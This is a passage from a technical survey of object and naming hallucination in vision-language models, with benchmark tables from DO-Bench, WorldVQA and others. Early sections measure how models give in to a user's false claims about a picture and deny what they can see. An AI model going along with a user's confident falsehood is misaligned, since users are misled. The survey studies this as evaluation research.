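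The test uses 124 generated scenes. Each contains one object that is out of place, such as a surfboard, and lacks a typical one, such as a kettle, which was edited out. Each scene comes with ten questions. Eight use the full picture, with one neutral question about each object and three that begin with a false claim. The claims about the surfboard start with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" and say that it is not there. The claims about the kettle say that it is. Because the picture stays the same, only the added claim can explain a change in the answer. The last two questions ask neutrally about the surfboard in cropped versions of the picture. The first crop shows the surfboard and the things around it, and the second shows only the surfboard.

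If the model finds the surfboard only in the crops, the problem was poor vision. If it finds it when asked neutrally and denies it after "I am certain", the problem was the text. Wang and colleagues turn this into two scores:

perception = 100 − average percentage of misses in the two crops

robustness = 100 × (1 − (A + B) / 2)

A is the average rate at which the model wrongly answers "no" about the object that is present, and B is the average rate at which it wrongly answers "yes" about the absent one. Both averages cover the four strengths of claim, with the neutral question and the strongest claim counting half as much as the two in between.

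| Model | Perception | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP and GPT-5.2 did about equally well on the crops, but their robustness scores are 76 points apart. A model that answered yes to everything would score 50 for robustness and 100 for perception, because the perception score doesn't penalise a wrong yes. LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored far below 50 for robustness, which means the false claims misled them so often that they would have done better by ignoring both the picture and the text.

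The robustness score reflects poor vision as well as suggestion, because it includes the neutral questions. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues separates the two by testing four sizes of InternVL2.5, an open model, on every combination of claim and crop. Closer crops reduced wrong denials at every strength of claim, and stronger claims increased them in every crop. The two effects were roughly independent for most model sizes. A closer crop therefore helps, but it doesn't cancel the effect of a misleading claim.

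A user's false claim also differs from an expectation that comes from the scene, because a model that accepts the claim when told "I am certain" may only be deferring to the user. In DO-Bench, the neutral question about the missing kettle comes closest to Lan and colleagues' test. The benchmark's pictures are mostly synthetic, but a smaller check with 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

### Details without a name

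Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLMs Need Words* that a VLM converts what is in a picture into words and then reasons with the words. In their account, when something has no common name, such as the point where a bicycle's top tube meets its head tube, the model produces an approximate description, which is often wrong.

In a matching task designed to test this, the model received two pictures, one with a marked point or object, and had to choose its match from four options in the other. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some targets were easy to name (object parts with common names, ten familiar shapes and the faces of celebrities), and others weren't (object parts without common names, computer-generated squiggles and the faces of people who don't exist).

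The models answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning. The researchers also compared each model's internal vectors for the marked regions. If the vectors for the right option were the most similar, the model contained the information it needed. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Target | Direct answer | After written reasoning | From internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
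| Part with a name | 53.8% | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Part without a name | 40.3% | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shape | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Squiggle | 57.1% | 37.7% | 86.1% |
| Celebrity | 83.9% | 85.2% | 92.8% |
| Unknown face | 65.7% | 63.8% | 74.1% |

The squiggles are the clearest case. The vectors were good enough for 86% accuracy, but the model reached only 57%, and it did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. It described features that the squiggles didn't have and then relied on those descriptions. Faces fit the theory less well, because celebrities were about 19 points easier than unknown faces in both the written answers and the vectors. For this model, most of the difference therefore arose before it put the answer into words. Models also matched painting styles better when they recognised the artist.

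Shahgir and colleagues looked for the names inside the models using a technique called Logit Lens. It applies the model's final output step to the vector for an image patch at an intermediate layer, which shows the word that the vector is closest to producing. For a patch of a star in Gemma 3 12B, the words were unrelated to the picture until about layer 30. After that, the patch produced "triangle" and "pointed", then "star" at about layer 34, and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. A patch of a squiggle produced "legs".

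If missing names are the problem, teaching the models names should help. The team taught two small models arbitrary names for the squiggles, using naming exercises that involved no matching between pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's score on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 62.8% with random strings such as "0QK2Z2", 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with ordinary nouns. Gemma 3 4B's score rose from 30.5% to 65.1% with random strings, 41.0% with human names and 50.5% with ordinary nouns. Learning names also gives a model practice in telling the squiggles apart, so some of the gain may come from that practice rather than from the names. But scores on the same squiggles varied widely with the type of name, which is hard to explain if the names were irrelevant.

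Names help with matching but are not necessary. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on 1,000 matching examples, without names, and it scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity. It also scored 90.5% on a set of mazes, up from 28.6%, although it had never trained on mazes. The architecture can therefore do better, and the weakness seems to come from how these models are usually trained. These results only cover matching, and it is still unknown how many of the invented details in ordinary captions come from a missing word.

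### Does the vision encoder lose the detail?

If the encoder gives a red traffic light and a green one the same vectors, the language model can only guess the colour. Some loss of this kind does happen. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP alone chose correctly between a true and a false statement about an object 83.3% of the time on POPE's random setting, while LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.3%. CLIP's score comes from comparing the text with one summary vector for the whole picture, but LLaVA receives a vector for every patch, so a poor CLIP score doesn't prove that the detail is gone. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) re-examined an earlier claim, also based on CLIP scores, that the encoder is the root of the problem, and concluded that the encoder's limits are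 not necessarily the only cause.

Lan and colleagues found that the vectors for different parts of a picture became more alike in the later layers of an encoder. By layer 23, little distinguished one area from another. This would fit with models missing small details, but very similar vectors can still differ in ways that the language model can use. Lan and colleagues offer the similarity only as a possible explanation.

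Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested the question more directly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the model's image tokens contained the right one. Their method also starts from Logit Lens, which they used to check, for example, whether "red" ranks above the other colours in the tokens that cover a red traffic light. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these rankings from every layer, and used a second probe to check for the object itself. Image tokens come before the question in the sequence, so the question can't have influenced them.

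The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. In those cases the model had apparently encoded the right answer but did not use it.

A probe can also be wrong, so the team calculated a lower limit. They added noise to the object in each picture and measured how much more often the probe then found nothing:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of finding nothing in the original) / (rate of finding nothing after noise)

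For example, if the probe found nothing in 15% of the original pictures and 60% of the noisy ones, the limit would be 1 − 15/60, or 75%. The actual limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does with noise. This could fail if the probe can predict "red" from other clues, such as the object being a fire engine.

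As a further check, Veikherman and colleagues increased the weight that the language model gave to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their explanation, although most of the errors remained.

Their result suggests that encoder loss is the smaller problem, at least for these two models, though it could still account for up to 39% of Qwen's errors. Every question was about an object that was really in the photograph, so the experiment can help explain why a model gives an umbrella the wrong colour, but not why it adds a bicycle.

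### The pull of earlier words

A VLM chooses each word partly based on the words before it, so one mistake can lead to another. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured this with 4,973 short conversations. In each one, the model appeared to have just described a picture in detail and made an error. The user then asked about the incorrect detail. The researchers also asked the same question on its own, without the earlier conversation.

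LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 71.2% of the questions correctly when they were asked alone, but 15.0% when they followed the false description. GPT-4V's score fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%, and it corrected the mistake in some of its replies. Its score without the description was low partly because it often refused to answer.

ChatGPT had written the false descriptions, so this test doesn't quite show models being misled by their own words. Zhong and colleagues had first run a smaller study with GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and another open model, in which the models made the errors themselves. They picked questions that a model could answer correctly when asked separately. When they asked these questions after the model's own false description, more than 59% of the answers repeated the error.

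*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to longer conversations, with 4,992 six-turn dialogues that introduce a false premise in the third turn. Accuracy collapsed in turns three to five and recovered considerably in the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The models evidently still had access to the information. But the recovery may not be due to the image alone, because the questions differ from turn to turn and the request to look again hints that something was wrong.

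The same pull could also help explain why long captions contain more errors, in addition to their giving the model more chances to be wrong. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the positions of real and invented objects in captions of 5,000 COCO photographs. If you pick one invented and one real object at random from a model's captions, the invented one comes later 74% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and 83% of the time for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

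Models may describe things that are not there because errors build up as the text gets longer, or because they run out of obvious things to mention and keep going. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, using three older open models and 500 photographs. In one experiment they cropped each picture to the central third, which left fewer objects to describe. In another they put two sentences of description in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier in the answer. Neither should have made much difference if length alone were responsible.

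Similarly, when Chen and colleagues asked models to begin with the smallest and least obvious things in the picture, invented objects came much earlier in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions, though the size of the shift varied between models. So invented objects tend to come late partly because models normally leave the hard objects until last. This also makes correlations between length and hallucination difficult to interpret. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, found that longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination, with a correlation of 0.44, but a difficult X-ray might cause both the length and the error.

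To find out which errors came from the text, Chen and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and gave the model its own caption up to the invented object. In some cases the model still produced the same word, so the text was enough to cause the error. In others the word changed, so the photograph had played some part, perhaps because something in it was ambiguous. The test separates the two kinds of error only roughly, because a plain grey image is an unusual input and may change the next word for other reasons.

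### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

VLMs usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the same prompt and picture can produce different captions. If an invented bicycle has a 95% chance of appearing, it will be in almost every caption. If the chance is 30%, it will appear in at least one of five captions 83% of the time, but in all five only 0.2% of the time. Researchers often remove this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely word, as Wang and colleagues did for the open models in DO-Bench. An error then repeats on every run, even if the wrong word was only slightly more likely than the next most likely word.

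Many invented objects reappear when the prompt is reworded. Zheng and colleagues gave the models five different prompts for each photograph and counted how many of the five answers contained each invented object. On average, only 30% of the mentions were of objects that appeared in just one answer. This figure overstates the consistency, because an object that appears in all five answers is counted five times. Each of the remaining objects was mentioned at least twice, so at least about 46% of the different invented objects appeared only once. The objects that reappeared were probably related to the picture, for example because they were likely in that kind of scene.

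The details vary much more when there is no picture at all. For each of several kinds of medical image, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times without attaching one. The diagnosis changed from run to run, but the answers leaned strongly towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. Neither this experiment nor Zheng and colleagues' shows how often a leading model would repeat an invented object if given the same photograph and prompt again.

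Wording matters in other ways too. *PARC* (2025) tested 22 models and found all of them sensitive to changes in the prompt, although they coped better with simple rephrasing, such as an instruction instead of a question, than with changes of meaning. *Tone Matters* (2026) describes a test that gives three open models the same task in five increasingly forceful versions. In a larger test with 800 images, *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models generally invented more when prompts were more forceful, though the pattern differed between models. The effect was most reliable when the prompt demanded a piece of text or a time that the picture didn't show.

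## How often do they name the right person, place or thing?

In WorldVQA, a 2026 naming test, the best models correctly name about half of the pictures. The researchers deliberately favoured difficult subjects. GPT-4o answered 22.2% of the WorldVQA questions correctly, compared with 77.5% in a 2025 test built from pictures featured on the Chinese Wikipedia. A naming score therefore means little unless you know how the researchers chose the pictures and which answers they accepted.

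### What WorldVQA tests

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether models can name the specific thing in a picture, such as a Bichon Frise rather than just a dog. CHAIR and POPE can't measure this. The researchers work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions in nine categories, and each question is about one picture and has one short answer. Sample answers in Kimi's *Introducing WorldVQA* include Chestnut Shortwing (a bird), Cape of Good Hope (a natural landmark), EgyptAir (a logo) and *Your Name* (a film).

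An answer has to be at least as specific as the reference answer, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise. An answer more specific than the reference counts as right. The prompt told the models to give as much detail as possible.

Zhou and colleagues required pictures without labels, watermarks or overlaid text, so that a model could not read the name instead of recognising the thing. They also left out questions that need arithmetic or a second fact. A model may recognise a company's logo without being able to give its founding date, so a wrong answer about the date would not show whether the model recognised the logo.

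WorldVQA measures specialised vocabulary as well as names, because some of its answers are kinds of thing. Kimi's samples include "roll cage", "floor exercise" and "direct-mail advertisement".

Ten annotators picked the subjects and were told to include a range from the very well known to the obscure. About 36% are specific to China. To reduce the chance that a model had trained on the same pictures, the team compared each one with two huge collections of web data, LAION and Common Crawl, and replaced near-duplicates, often with screenshots from videos.

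An annotator who had not seen the reference answer then tried each question, and any disagreement led to a review. Gemini 3 Pro also checked whether each picture was enough to support the answer. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. People checked 160 of these decisions and disagreed with three.

### The first results

Zhou and colleagues tested sixteen models. The table shows results for ten of them on the 3,000 questions that are not about people. The "wrong or too general" column is 100% minus the other two shares.

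| Model | Right | Not attempted | Wrong or too general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 0.1% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 9.1% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
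| Kimi-VL-16B | 12.0% | 3.3% | 84.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 have scores too close to rank one above the other. With 3,000 questions, chance could move either score by almost two points. The ten-point gap between these two and the next models is much too large to be due to chance.

The last column counts both answers that were too general and names that were wrong. In the nature category, models often answered "flower" when asked for the species. An archivist could still use "flower" as a keyword, but a wrong species name would put a false record in the catalogue. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many errors were of each kind, so the share of wrong names is lower than the figures in the last column by an unknown amount.

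Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Qwen3-VL got 17.7% right with 32 billion parameters and 23.5% with 235 billion. One would expect this if models have to store the names in their parameters during training, since larger models have more room.

### How the scores treat unanswered questions

GPT-5.1 left 16.3% of the questions unanswered, far more than any other model in the test. Zhou and colleagues report two further scores to take this into account. One is the share of attempted questions that a model got right:

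right when attempted = right / (100% − not attempted) = 24.5 / 83.7 = 29.3%

The other is an F-score. Their text describes it as the harmonic mean of this figure and the attempt rate, which would give GPT-5.1 a score of 43.4. The published score is 26.7, which is the harmonic mean of 29.3% and the model's overall accuracy:

F = 2 × 24.5 × 29.3 / (24.5 + 29.3) = 26.7

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChineseSimpleVQA*, define the F-score for a similar test in this second way, so the mistake is probably in the WorldVQA paper's description and not in its numbers. It is the same F1 score used for lists of keywords, with "right when attempted" as precision and overall accuracy as recall. The formula can also be rearranged:

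F = right / (right + wrong + ½ × not attempted)

This scoring therefore penalises an unanswered question half as much as a wrong answer. Plain accuracy penalises both equally, which favours models that always guess.

About 71% of the answers GPT-5.1 gave were wrong or too general, which doesn't fit well with Zhou and colleagues' interpretation that it cautiously answered only when certain. GPT-5.2 attempted many more questions and got almost the same share of them right (29.5%). If GPT-5.1 had been good at choosing which questions to skip, its answers should have been clearly more accurate than GPT-5.2's, though the two models may differ in other ways too. All the models that Zhou and colleagues asked to state their confidence were also badly overconfident.

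WorldVQA measures how often a model fails to name things that have a known name. Because every question in the test has a known answer, it can't measure how often a model makes up a name when it should give none, as with the woman with the red umbrella in Seattle.

### People

The remaining 500 questions are about well-known people. WorldVQA gives no scores on them for closed models, which are available only through the company's own service or its partners, because these models refused to answer too often. Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules. Since a refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, they left the questions about people out of every model's overall score.

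OpenAI reported a refusal rate above 98% for GPT-4V in 2023. A model that refused that often would answer fewer than ten of the 500 questions, too few to estimate its accuracy. That rate does not apply to current models, because companies have different policies.

The six open models in WorldVQA did answer questions about people. Their F-scores on those questions were 50.9 for Kimi K2.5, 26.2 for Qwen3-VL-235B, and between 7.4 and 13.1 for the other four. Kimi K2.5 did slightly better on people than on everything else, where it scored 46.8, while the other four all did worse on people. So most of the models that will name a public figure still gave the wrong name or none for the large majority of the people in this test.

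These results cover only notable people, so they don't measure how often models give a private person someone else's name. That mistake could do more harm than failing to recognise an actor.

A closed model may usually give no name for people in archive images, however well it recognises buildings and birds.

### Common and obscure subjects

To find out whether the difficult questions were about rare things, Zhou and colleagues measured how common each answer was by its frequency rank in the vocabulary of MetaCLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Questions that most models got right were mostly about frequent terms, and harder questions tended to have rarer answers.

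The frequency of a term is only a rough guide to how many pictures of the thing are in the training data. The title *Your Name*, for instance, is made of two very common words, so their frequency is a poor measure of how often stills from the film appear online. Rare subjects can also be harder for other reasons. An obscure bird may look almost the same as three related species, in which case more pictures of it might not help much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rarity explains the difficulty and that unclear pictures do not. They had people review all the hardest questions again, which supports their conclusion about unclear pictures, but a correlation cannot show whether subjects are hard to name because they are rare or because they resemble other things.

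The table shows F-scores by category for five models, with the number of questions in each category.

| Category | Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 142 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 54.9 | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| Brands and logos | 260 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 35.2 |
| Objects and products | 437 | 48.1 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 26.6 | 19.1 |
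| Entertainment | 511 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 19.1 |
| Culture and arts | 506 | 47.2 | 43.0 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 17.8 |
| Vehicles | 306 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 30.7 | 26.2 |
| Nature | 326 | 45.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 |
| Places and buildings | 512 | 44.7 | 46.8 | 36.5 | 29.1 | 20.6 |

Eleven of the sixteen models scored highest in the sports category. That category is the smallest, with 142 questions, so each score could be off by about eight points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that sports and brands are easier because the web has many pictures of them.

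The full results only partly support the paper's claim that models are good at popular culture and weak on nature and culture. Of the eight categories, entertainment (films, television and games) was the worst for ten of the sixteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and both Qwen models. GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did worst on nature, and Gemini 3 Pro did worst on places and buildings.

Models do consistently well on sports and brands, but no other category is reliably easy or hard across models. The scores also depend on how obscure the annotators' choices were within each category. If the place pictures showed only famous landmarks, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle, places would look like the easiest category.

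### Why WorldVQA scores are lower than everyday accuracy

Zhou and colleagues built the test to be hard. They gave all candidate questions to five leading models, which they do not name, and threw out those that all five answered correctly. They then sorted the rest by how many models answered correctly and randomly removed some of the easy ones. In the final set, 31% of the questions are easy, 41% are medium (one or two models were right) and 28% are hard (none was right).

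This selection almost fixes the average score in advance. The published definition of "easy" is more than three models right, which leaves no place for questions that exactly three got right, so assume that easy questions had three or four. The average accuracy of the five screening models on the final set must then lie between these limits, provided that they give the same answers again:

lowest = 31% × 3/5 + 41% × 1/5 + 28% × 0 = 27%

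highest = 31% × 4/5 + 41% × 2/5 + 28% × 0 = 41%

These limits would apply even if the five models had named 95% of the original candidates correctly, so the fact that no model in the paper reached 50% is weak evidence that naming is generally unreliable. The scores are better suited to comparing models, though any model used in the screening is at a disadvantage because it starts with no correct answers on the hard questions.

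Ordinary photographs are often easier than those in WorldVQA, because people photograph famous buildings more often than obscure ones, and a menu, shop sign or museum label in the picture may contain the name. In other ways WorldVQA is easier. Its annotators chose clear pictures with only one plausible answer, and a question such as "What bird is in the picture?" specifies the kind of thing to name. A model that describes a holiday photograph without such a question also has to select which things to name.

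The results also call for caution because Moonshot AI makes both the test and Kimi K2.5, which came second. The annotators took their first subjects from the company's internal word lists, and Kimi was one of the two models that suggested more. This could have favoured subjects that Kimi recognises. Using Gemini 3 Pro as a checker could also have favoured Gemini, if it was more likely to approve pictures whose subjects it recognised. There is no direct evidence of either bias, but Kimi and Gemini are the two models with the ten-point lead.

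### Two tests with higher scores

ChineseSimpleVQA, which Gu and colleagues built at Alibaba, shows how much the choice of pictures matters. They started with 6,546 pictures from Chinese Wikipedia's "Picture of the Day", a column for outstanding images. The final test has 1,100 of them, with two questions each. The first asks only what is in the picture (a chestnut, for example). The second asks for a fact about that thing without naming it, such as the plant family it belongs to.

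| Model | Right on what it is | Right on the fact |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 79.1% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 77.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32.0% | 33.4% |

GPT-4o's 77.5% is 55 points above its WorldVQA score. Gu and colleagues also removed questions that all four of their screening models got right, which cut the collection from 5,009 pictures to 3,058, so screening alone can't explain the difference. Some of their recognition questions accept a general term such as "tornado". Wikipedia's featured pictures are also likely to show subjects that have their own articles and many other photographs online.

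GPT-4o wrote the first versions of the questions, checked them and graded the answers, which could have helped it. But the best Claude and Gemini models scored about the same as GPT-4o, and the ranking did not change when Gu and colleagues used other models as graders.

The open models at the bottom of the table did slightly better on the fact question than on the recognition question, even though the fact question depends on knowing what is in the picture. Gu and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that names a spider's family instead of its species. It gets the recognition question wrong but can still name the right order, because the family and the species belong to the same order. A correct answer about a thing therefore doesn't prove that the model identified it.

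The same problem affects SimpleVQA, an earlier benchmark of about 2,000 questions in English and Chinese, on which model makers often report scores. According to Zhou and colleagues, its questions often combine recognition with other knowledge or with reading text. VentureBeat reported SimpleVQA scores from April 2026 of 72.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.3 for Meta's Muse Spark, 61.1 for GPT-5.4 and 57.4 for Grok 4.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 44.3 on WorldVQA, so reporting only the SimpleVQA score makes the model look much better.

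### Scores from mid-2026

Several companies have since run WorldVQA on newer models, but not under the same conditions. *Seed2.1*, ByteDance Seed's page for its new model family, has scores for the ordinary version. Kimi (2026) published scores for a variant called "ForceAnswer" when it announced its K3 model in July. Kimi does not define the variant there, but the name suggests that the models had to answer. StepFun's *Step 3.7 Flash* (2026) has scores for models that could search for similar images while answering.

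| Model | Ordinary version (ByteDance) | ForceAnswer (Kimi) | With visual search (StepFun) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.1 Pro | 53.0 | – | – |
| Seed2.1 Turbo | 48.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.6 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 56.7 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 51.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 41.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 39.1 | – |
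| Step 3.7 Flash | – | – | 58.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | – | 56.0 |
| GLM-5V Turbo | – | – | 47.8 |

GPT-5.5 is the only model with all three scores, and they differ by up to 20 points. Scores from different columns can't be compared, but some rankings compare them anyway. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, ranks Step 3.7 Flash with search above both Seed2.1 Pro without search and Kimi K3 in the forced version.

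Forcing a model to answer can raise its accuracy because some guesses are right. If GPT-5.1 had answered the questions it skipped and been right as often as on the others, its score would have risen from 24.5% to 29.3%. GPT-5.5's rise from 34.6% to 38.5% could have the same cause or come from other differences in how the two companies ran the test.

Progress since the first results is also hard to measure. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 (34.6 against 28.0), Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored three points lower than Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini result may not be a real decline, because ByteDance does not state whether its scores include the questions about people. If Gemini 3 Pro's 47.4% were recalculated over all 3,500 questions, with every question about a person counted as wrong, it would fall to 40.6%.

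Comparisons within a column are safer. In Kimi's column, Claude Fable 5 scores almost 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, which suggests that naming without search can still improve a lot. Fable 5's score may include some answers from Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a request, but this would more likely have lowered the score than raised it.

Each of the three sets of results comes from a company that makes one of the models compared. ByteDance's and StepFun's own models have the top scores in their respective columns, while Kimi's results place a competitor's model above its own. WorldVQA's questions and answers are public, so later models may have been trained on them. None of the tables includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

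### Several named things in one picture

Most questions in these tests are about one thing, but a team photograph, a supermarket shelf or a film poster contains many. If a model had an 80% chance of naming each of four actors correctly, and the chances were independent, it would get all four right only 41% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a model that recognises the film from its poster can name the whole cast from memory, while one that misidentifies the film may get every name wrong.

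*M3-VQA* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 13,125 questions about 10,565 pictures, with an average of 2.8 entities per question. Some of the entities are in the picture and others are in the wording of the question. For example, one picture shows two cats, and the question is which country most of the breeds come from if Siamese is included. Other questions take several steps. To say where the sport played in a stadium originated, a model must recognise the stadium in Aveiro, Portugal, recall that it is for football and then name football's country of origin.

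Many questions have more than one answer, so Ma and colleagues score a model by dividing the number of answers that appear in both its list and the reference list by the number that appear in either. A model that answers "France" when the reference is "France and Japan" gets 50%.

The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32.6%, and GPT-4o scored 27.5%. Ma and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's score may be low because it tends to refuse questions about people. Seven models averaged 15.6% even without the picture, partly by guessing and partly because the questions contain some of the names.

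The same seven models averaged 24.5% with the picture alone, 34.7% when they also received the names of the entities, and 49.9% when they received the exact Wikipedia sentences that contain the needed facts. Missing names therefore cause some of the failures, though this experiment may overstate how many, because in a chain of questions the supplied names could include an intermediate answer, such as "football" for the stadium, as well as the name of what is in the picture.

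On M3-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 30.8% on questions with one entity, 35.5% with two, 36.2% with three and 29.2% with four or more. These results don't show that naming gets worse as a picture becomes more crowded. Ma and colleagues explain that questions with more entities usually give more of the names in the text. The benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't show how often a model names everything in a picture correctly. All the models tested are from 2024 or early 2025.

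### Names newer than the training data

A model cannot have learned the name of something that appeared after its training data was collected. The answer to one of Kimi's sample questions for WorldVQA, about the exact model of a phone, is "iPhone 17 Pro", which went on sale in September 2025. A model with older training data could at best guess the number from earlier iPhones. This may also explain why, in minimaxir's test, Llama 4 Scout tentatively gave the cast of an older Fantastic Four film when shown the poster for a newer one.

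In *Worldwide LiveVQA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test of this kind from news sites, YouTube videos and academic platforms. It has 234,000 images and about 171,000 visual entities, from material in ten languages dated August to December 2025. Some questions only require naming the entity, and others require several steps of reasoning across languages. Without a search tool, the 15 models they tested did little better than random guessing.

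That result combines recognition with the harder questions, so it doesn't measure how often models give the wrong name. It also applies to recent news, not to all new photographs, because a picture taken last week can show something that has been in the training data for years, such as the Space Needle.

Search helped, but the models that could search were almost twice as accurate in English as in the other languages, so a user who asks about a local event in Portuguese or Arabic should expect more errors than these models' English scores suggest. After Huang, Liu and colleagues trained models on the new material, the models recalled more of it, but they often failed again when the question was reworded or the picture was rotated or flipped.

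## When a name is wrong, did the model fail to see, recognise or remember?

Suppose someone shows a VLM the Seattle photograph and asks which year the tower dates from. To answer "1962", the model needs a picture that shows enough of the tower. It then has to link the picture to the name "Space Needle", which researchers call entity recognition, and the name to the date, which they call knowledge recall. If it answers "1889", fog may have hidden the top of the tower, the model may have mistaken it for the Eiffel Tower, or the model may have recognised the Space Needle but recalled the wrong date.

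A tester can separate these cases by giving the model the correct result of one step at a time. If the model gets a date wrong from the image but right once the tester types "Space Needle" into the question, it already contained the fact. Two 2026 studies used this method and seem to disagree. One found that most errors came from recognition, while the other found that the largest group came from facts missing from the models.

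### Most errors on ViQuAE were wrong identifications

In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used the 1,257 test questions of ViQuAE, a benchmark of factual questions about things that are pictured but not named. One such question might be "When was this tower built?"

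Min and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, to judge from the reasoning behind each wrong answer whether the tested model had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average, 76.3% of the errors were classified this way. When the researchers asked those questions again with the name in place of the picture, the models got 84.9% of them right. So out of 100 errors, about 65 were misidentifications where the model answered correctly once it was given the name. In another 11 or 12, the model had misidentified the entity and also answered incorrectly when given the name. The remaining 24 were not misidentifications.

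The 84.9% probably slightly overstates the importance of recognition. Min and colleagues retried only the questions that had gone wrong, and because these models choose their words partly at random, some answers might have come out right on a second attempt even without the name. Besides removing the need to recognise the entity, typing in the name also lets the model recall the fact from a word instead of a picture, which is often easier for models even when they recognise the entity.

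As in ChineseSimpleVQA, a wrong name doesn't always lead to a wrong fact. Min and colleagues also asked Qwen3.5-9B to name what was in the same 1,257 pictures. It got 41.6% of the names and 55.9% of the factual questions right, so for at least 14 of every 100 pictures it gave the right fact in one test and the wrong name in the other. The wording of the factual questions may have helped by narrowing down the answer.

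### What a distinctive detail is worth

Reasoning gives a model time to look for identifying details. One of Min and colleagues' examples is a painting of two bearded men in a dim room. A model that describes the robes and the book may misidentify it as *The Two Doctors*, a painting by Tissot. If the model notices the two keys beside the seated man, it may remember that keys are Saint Peter's attribute and correctly name Saints Peter and Paul.

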